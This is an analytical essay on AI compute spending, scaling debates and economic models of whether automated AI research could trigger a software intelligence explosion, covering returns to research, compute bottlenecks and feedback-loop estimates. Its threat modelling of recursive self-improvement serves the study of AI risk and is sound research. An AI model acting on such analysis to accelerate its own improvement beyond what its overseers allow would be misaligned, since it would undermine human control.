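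The investors who sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 were wrong about future spending on compute. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that the raw computing power of the largest training systems rises about 3.55-fold a year, while the computing power each dollar buys rises about 1.4-fold, so spending on the largest system would grow about 2.5-fold a year. By the post's figures, a system with 100,000 H100 chips cost $4–5 billion, and the 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips planned for a site in Abilene, Texas, would cost roughly $22–28 billion.

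This is strong evidence against the forecast that efficiency would reduce total demand for chips. It is much weaker evidence that efficiency raised demand, because nobody can observe what companies would have spent if methods had not improved. Capital spending also covers buildings, ordinary cloud services and chips that run models for customers.

Companies might also keep scaling when the returns are poor. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that proposing a larger model is less risky than proposing an untested technique and easier to fit into quarterly planning. Rising budgets could reflect this preference as well as high returns.

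### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released that February. Each earlier numbered GPT model had used more compute than the one before.

OpenAI may have been short of chips. New data centres take time to build, and until they open, a larger training run leaves fewer chips for everything else. In the model above, the developer would like to raise $C$ but can't. If this was the main reason, training runs should grow again as new data centres open.

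Post-training may also have offered better returns than pre-training. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that raising this spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. OpenAI's o3 was more capable than GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's index despite predicting text less well. A company that has spent little on reinforcement learning gains more from doing extra reinforcement learning on a modest base model than from training a bigger base model. Total training compute can then fall for a while, until reinforcement learning runs become as large as pre-training runs.

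Companies may already use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the OpenAI co-founder said this seemed to be the case, though he was relying on social media posts.

OpenAI may also have moved compute into experiments and inference. Patel cited public estimates that the company spends $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. At the cost DeepSeek reported for V3, that would pay for more than 800 training runs of the same size. Sutskever, who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), added that his rivals have set aside much of their funding for inference.

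Spending on inference grows only if use grows faster than prices fall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, performed better on most benchmarks and cost about a tenth as much to use, according to Amodei. Customers who switched from GPT-4 would have spent more in total only if they bought more than about ten times as many tokens.

Under all of these explanations, OpenAI's total spending on compute could rise while one training run shrinks. GPT-5 therefore contradicts the claim that savings always go into larger training runs, but not the broader claim that companies reinvest them. The distinction also matters for Amodei's forecast, because he expected companies to use DeepSeek's innovations in models that cost billions of dollars to train. But at V3's cost per FLOP, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, would cost only about $180 million.

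### Small models that beat larger, older ones

Sara Hooker, formerly vice president of research at the AI company Cohere, is among the best-known critics of scaling. Her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) argues that the link between training compute and performance has become highly uncertain. Techniques such as instruction tuning, distillation and step-by-step reasoning improve models a great deal but add little training compute. Scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, and Anthropic's loss figures for Claude support this point.

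Hooker's main examples are small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B beats Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. She argues that Sutton's bitter lesson can't explain such results.

But these comparisons count parameters, not training compute. Falcon's developer trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion, so at 6 FLOP per parameter per token the runs took

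$$\text{Falcon 180B: } 6 \times (1.8 \times 10^{11}) \times (3.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{24}$$

$$\text{Llama 3 8B: } 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

Falcon has about 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but took only about 5 times as much compute to train. A fivefold saving is large, though some of it may reflect Falcon's inefficient training rather than progress across the field. The example is consistent with Sutton's argument, because Llama 3 8B came from the same general learning method, applied to far more text.

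For commercial reasons, training compute had also stopped rising and falling with model size. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* reports that until March 2023 developers generally chose the model size that minimized training compute, and only later accepted longer training to make models cheaper to use. Llama 3 70B was no larger than Llama 2 70B, but Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens of text, up from about 2 trillion, which increased the training compute.

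Hooker also plots results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. A growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters score below the best model under that size. That number includes badly trained models, and it could grow simply because people submit more models. It doesn't show that the best small model beats the best large model of the same date.

Pilz and colleagues' access effect predicts that small new models will beat large old ones, so the pattern fits both positions. Hooker herself writes that better optimization and architecture determine the return on each unit of compute, and in the spending model, a higher return can lead a developer to buy more compute.

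Hooker's stronger claim is that the returns to scaling are running out. She told Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, that most companies won't quadruple the size of their models each year because the architecture is saturating. She has a commercial interest in this view, since her start-up, Adaption Labs, is developing models that adapt to new tasks without expensive retraining. Its approach also uses compute, but when a model answers, where she thinks each unit achieves much more than in pre-training. Her disagreement with the large companies is therefore partly about when to use compute.

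Dubach notes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026) that Hooker's paper appeared as the largest cloud companies were committing another $500 billion to AI hardware. Hooker had written in 2024 that systems would probably keep getting bigger in the short term, so continued spending is consistent with her view.

### Sutskever's age of research

Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and roughly 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. GPT-3 and the scaling laws gave companies a low-risk way to improve models by adding data and compute, so everyone adopted it. But pre-training data is finite, and he doubts a hundredfold increase in scale would now transform what models can do. He concludes that an age of research has returned, "just with big computers".

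In the spending model's terms, he expects the value curve for current methods to flatten, which would weaken the case for making today's training runs larger. But a new method could start a new curve and make large amounts of compute valuable again, as reinforcement learning on reasoning has already done once.

Sutskever thinks that having much more compute still helps a company build the very best system, especially when every company uses similar methods, but he claims that research needs less. The original transformer experiments used at most 64 chips each, which he compares to about two of today's. He argues that SSI, which has raised $3 billion, is closer to its rivals in research compute than the totals suggest, because they spend so much on inference and product work. Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after researchers had validated it at larger and larger scales,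 and Sutskever agreed.

The cost of running frontier models is more direct evidence on the disagreement. It rose several-fold a year in Gundlach and colleagues' price data, whereas it should have fallen if small models were replacing large ones at the frontier. Leading companies were still using more compute to set records, increasingly while the models were generating answers.

The size of training runs is better evidence for Hooker and Sutskever. GPT-5 and many recent Claude models advanced the frontier without record-size training runs, and METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. Research and later training evidently contributed a great deal, though both use compute that a count of training FLOP may leave out.

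A company that led the field with far less total compute than its rivals would be the clearest sign that better methods can replace scale. DeepSeek came close in January 2025, but Amodei estimated that V3 was about 7 to 10 months behind US models and guessed that DeepSeek had a third to a half as many chips as the major US companies. SSI had no product when Sutskever spoke, so it was still an untested case.

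## How far algorithms could advance without more compute

Suppose a company could get no more chips, but AI systems took over its research. Better methods would let the same chips run more of these systems, which might find still better methods. If progress then kept accelerating without new chips or people, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

The need for compute is an obstacle to such an explosion in two ways. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and some innovations help only in large training runs. With a fixed stock of chips, a company can't run more experiments of a given size or make its largest run larger.

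### Compute for experiments

Leading companies use far more compute on experiments than on training the models they release. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate from Epoch AI that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

Individual discoveries have needed much less compute. Barnett added up the compute used for experiments in the papers that introduced the 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The AdamW optimizer took about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP and FlashAttention about $6.2 \times 10^{20}$, each less than a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute. Either a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute or a cap of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the 36.

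However, among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the FLOP used rose 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), faster than computing power got cheaper. If these trends continue to 2028, Barnett projects that a typical innovation will take $10^{24}$ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Some of the growth may reflect the compute researchers had rather than the compute they needed, since teams with more hardware ran larger experiments.

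Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and the later, larger tests a company would want before risking a flagship run on a new idea. They also reflect what researchers used when compute was fairly abundant. Under a strict limit, researchers would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

Whether a very large number of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can compensate for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output, and at 0 the two work only in fixed proportions.

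*Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this elasticity for AI research from changes in the relative price of researchers and compute. It gives two contradictory estimates, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also reports. The elasticity was 2.58 with all research compute as the input, and −0.10, which is zero within the margin of error, with experiments at the scale of frontier models as the input.

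Suppose that researchers and compute start out equally important, and a company multiplies its researchers by 1,000 without adding chips. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2.58, research output rises about 330-fold. At 0.5, output doesn't quite double, however many researchers the company adds, and at 0 it doesn't rise at all.

The right value depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. In the DataComp-LM tests, small runs ranked data-selection methods much as larger runs did, which suggests that researchers could learn a lot with little compute. But small runs may miss methods that are better only at scale. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experts disagree wildly about compute bottlenecks and that experiments are the best way to make progress on the question. One option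 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper one is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Returns to research effort

Even with enough compute for experiments, research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Researchers can remove duplicated text from web data only once, for example. The parameter $r$ measures how steeply the returns diminish. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought defines it by asking how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $Q$ is all the research effort so far, then

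$$A \propto Q^{r}$$

and each doubling of $Q$ multiplies efficiency by $2^r$.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research they can do. Each doubling of $Q$ takes twice as much work as the one before, but the AI workforce is also $2^r$ times as large, so the doubling takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long. At $r = 0.8$, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and progress slows. At $r = 1.2$, each takes 13% less time, and progress keeps accelerating. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use this argument to explain how a feedback loop could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

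Steady growth in the number of chips would speed up progress but wouldn't move it across the threshold. The forum post *More compute -> people run more experiments -> higher chance to discover better algorithms* points out that the product of two exponentials is still an exponential.

For $r$ above 1, the equations send efficiency to infinity after

$$\frac{1}{(r-1)\,g} \text{ years}$$

where $g$ is the yearly growth rate of $Q$ when the process begins. With $g = 1$, this takes 1 year at $r = 2$, 5 years at $r = 1.2$ and 50 years at $r = 1.02$. Real efficiency would hit a physical limit first, but the formula shows that an $r$ barely above 1 would produce nothing that looks like an explosion for decades. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) cites a 90% interval for $r$ of 0.73 to 2.09. It proves that when $r$ may lie arbitrarily close to 1, the average waiting time is infinite, even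 if an explosion is certain to come eventually.

Davidson and Houlden's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) includes a limit on efficiency and an initial speedup from automation. They estimate about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers".

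### From the yearly rate of progress to $r$

Researchers estimate $r$ by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale:

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

The formula follows from $A \propto Q^r$ when effort grows at a steady rate, because cumulative effort then grows at the same rate.

Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, which gives $g_R = 0.86$. Ho and Whitfill also calculated a growth rate that includes experiment compute. They gave compute a weight of two-thirds, because it accounts for about that share of research spending, and assumed that it grows 3.7-fold a year, which gives a combined rate of 1.15.

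| Yearly efficiency gain | $r$, counting staff only | $r$, counting staff and experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 3-fold | 1.28 | 0.96 |
| 10-fold | 2.68 | 2.00 |

The first row is roughly the rate in controlled experiments at a fixed small scale, the second is the 2024 estimate for pre-training, and the third is Ho's best guess for training as a whole. The forecast is no explosion at 1.6-fold a year and an explosion at tenfold under either measure of effort. At threefold, it depends on whether experiment compute counts as research effort.

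Published values of $r$ vary just as widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects central estimates ranging from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, and Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. Ho writes in his essay for Epoch AI that some analyses of an intelligence explosion relied on overly conservative estimates.

A tenfold rate doesn't necessarily justify the highest values of $r$, though. Ho's figure includes gains from post-training and better data, and companies have raised their spending on both. Research effort should include that spending, which would raise $g_R$ and lower $r$. It should also include the use of AI in research. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. An estimate of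 $r$ that counts only employees as research effort would be too high, because it would attribute the AI's contribution to them.

### Whether scale-dependent gains inflate $r$

Past rates of algorithmic progress were measured in years when training runs kept growing. If part of the measured gain depended on that growth, it would disappear when compute stopped growing, and the true $r$ would be lower. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a forum discussion of the LSTM and transformer experiments, states that a software-only explosion therefore looks unlikely, or would at least be quite slow.

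In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts the logic of the objection but argues that the effect is probably small. He imagines that mixture of experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in runs of $10^{20}$ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in runs of $10^{25}$ FLOP. A researcher who counted the full factor of 4 as progress in methods would greatly overestimate how much a company with fixed compute could have gained.

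However, Davidson doubts that companies measure progress this way. He describes a company that trains a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and another with $3 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026. From the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, the company calculates that those methods would have needed $10^{26}$ FLOP to match the new model. The gain is

$$\frac{10^{26}}{3 \times 10^{25}} \approx 3.3$$

which Davidson rounds to 3. If mixture of experts was already among the 2025 methods, their scaling curve includes its growing advantage, so the company doesn't count that growth again as new progress. The only inflation comes from methods introduced during the year, and only from a threefold increase in compute.

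To remove it, the company would train a model with its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale of $10^{25}$ FLOP. In Davidson's example, the 2025 methods would need $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match this smaller model, so the gain falls to a factor of 2.5. He guesses that the rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from calculations like the first one. If so, the tenfold figure would need only a modest correction.

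Whether the effect is modest depends on where $r$ starts. Lowering the annual efficiency gain from 3.3 times to 2.5 times reduces it by 24% on a logarithmic scale, and $r$ falls by the same proportion. When the calculation includes both staff and experiment compute, $r$ drops from 1.05 to 0.80, which turns an explosion into a slowdown. If efficiency were actually improving tenfold a year, the same proportional cut would leave $r$ at about 1.5. Davidson's conclusion that the effect is small is therefore safe only if efficiency is improving much faster than threefold a year.

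Davidson's invented numbers may exaggerate the problem for recent methods. In his example, the gain grows by a third when compute triples. The gain from the layer-adding method that Chen and colleagues tested grew far more slowly, at a pace that would add only about 7% per tripling. Applying that pace to Davidson's example would lower $r$ by about 5%. For some kinds of progress, the correction could have the opposite sign. Forethought cites a study which found that data filtering helps less as compute grows, so its gain would be larger at the old scale than at the new one.

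AI companies could determine the size of the effect. Davidson wants them to publish both calculations, one at the new model's scale and one with the new methods at the old scale. The extra run in his example would use a third as much compute as training the new flagship, or less if the company already fits scaling curves to smaller versions of its models. To calculate $r$ from the corrected gain, outsiders would also need to know how fast the company's staff, experiment compute and use of AI in research had grown.

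Even a large correction would describe only the methods researchers have found so far. Forethought's notes suggest that each increase in scale may make new innovations possible. A company with enough compute for runs of $10^{32}$ FLOP might then have many more improvements to find than one limited to $10^{27}$, even if neither could buy another chip. This could make an explosion more likely after companies build more data centres, although nobody has evidence about methods that work only at such scales.

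If most algorithmic gains depend on scale, a regulatory cap on the size of training runs would hold back capability for longer than a constant threefold yearly gain implies. But a government that let training runs grow would find it harder to suppress new algorithms, because large runs make good methods more obvious. In Forethought's example, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 today, so someone would soon notice.

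### How strong the feedback is now

Full automation is an assumption in the simple model of $r$. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, instead looks at whether the feedback from today's partial automation can sustain itself. The condition is

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_R \times \varepsilon_C > 1$$

The first factor is the return to research. The second, $\varepsilon_R$, is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third, $\varepsilon_C$, is the number of points that better algorithms add for each unit increase in log efficiency.

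Cunningham and his co-authors assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so the first factor is $\ln 3 / \ln 3 = 1$. They estimate the third factor at about 6.5 from the relationship between training compute and index scores. The loop would then sustain itself if one more point of capability raised research productivity by $1/6.5$, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

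The recent effect appears to be smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and in a later survey Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That is about 9% per point, which brings the whole product to 0.56. The paper therefore concludes that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

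That conclusion is sensitive to two of the inputs. The paper describes the fourfold gain as very likely an overestimate, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. But the assumed threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress may be too low. The table keeps the other inputs fixed.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Strength of feedback at 3-fold yearly progress | Strength of feedback at 10-fold yearly progress |
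|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The loop rises above 1 only when the highest productivity gain is combined with the fastest progress. But these figures are averages over more than a year, and the paper points to signs that the return to capability is rising. Naam is more sceptical in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* and calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

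METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace. This is consistent with a strengthening feedback loop but doesn't prove a self-sustaining one, in which progress would keep accelerating even if staff and compute stopped growing. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions critics who attribute the company's growth to spending on compute.

### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

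Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, argues that copies of a weak AI researcher cannot replace a strong one, however many there are. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), he divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. He defines capability as the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as the amount of work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

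Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, but the tasks left to people still limit progress. In Tadepalli's main version, unlimited AI work on half of all tasks would raise research output only about sixfold. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows.

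The efficiency condition is that AI must become cheaper to run at a rate faster than research effort grows. Tadepalli's central estimates are growth rates of 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for effort:

$$r_E = \frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07$$

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The corresponding return is 3.45, well above the required 1.

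Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect his reading of scattered evidence. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws, so it is the more likely bottleneck. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

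The choice of efficiency data therefore matters a great deal. Tadepalli gives half the weight in the central rate to the roughly threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues inferred from open-weight prices. The other half is split equally among the language-model study by Ho and colleagues, the ImageNet study by Erdil and Besiroglu, and an estimate of scale-independent progress since 2012 of only 9% a year. Leaving out the 9% estimate would raise $r_E$ from 1.07 to about 1.26.

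In his distribution, efficiency also improves tenfold or more a year in only about 1% of draws, and the median is 2.5-fold. Ho's tenfold guess doesn't directly conflict with this, because it concerns training compute, whereas Tadepalli's model depends on the efficiency of running AI systems. But if running them had become ten times as efficient each year, the efficiency condition would easily be met.

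Tadepalli's model doesn't include experiment compute. If a shortage of experiments would stop progress, as Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate implies, an explosion could fail to happen even in draws where both conditions hold. People also always do some of the tasks in the model, so it can't describe fully automated research.

### Efficiency gains that AI systems already find

AI systems can already make training code much faster. Anthropic gives its models the code that trains a small language model and asks them to speed it up. Its models made the code about three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026.

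Because the task starts from the same code each time, the rise in speedup from 3-fold to 52-fold in eleven months shows how much better models have become at optimizing that code, not that algorithms are improving more than 20-fold a year. A 52-fold speedup is possible only because the starting code was very inefficient, and frontier developers have far less waste left to remove. DeepSeek-V3's training already used about 35% of its chips' peak speed, so perfect engineering could have made the same calculation at most three times as fast. The task also gives a clear score quickly, while the value of a new architecture may become clear only after an expensive training run.

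*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains how such abilities could produce a growth spurt that soon ends. Suppose training has two necessary parts that cost the same. Even if AI made one of them free, the total cost would only halve, and further progress would require AI to improve the other part.

In METR's July 2026 tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Running more copies of those agents would therefore have added little, though stronger models have come out since.

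Research judgement may be closer to what an explosion would require. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with its own researchers' decisions. Claude Mythos Preview's choices were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The comparison didn't measure how much training compute the better choices saved. Measuring that would require giving AI agents a frontier developer's current methods and a budget for experiments, then testing their improvements in a large training run.
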